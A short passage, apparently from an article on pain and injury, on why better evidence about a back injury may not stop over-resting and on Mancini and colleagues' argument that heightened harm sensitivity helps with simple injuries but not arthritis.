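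That person could have an accurate belief about their back and still rest too much, so better evidence about the injury wouldn't help unless it brought the estimate below 29 per cent. Similarly, Mancini and colleagues argue that extra sensitivity to harm would have protected an animal with a simple injury, which heals with rest, but that people with arthritis generally get worse if they stop moving.
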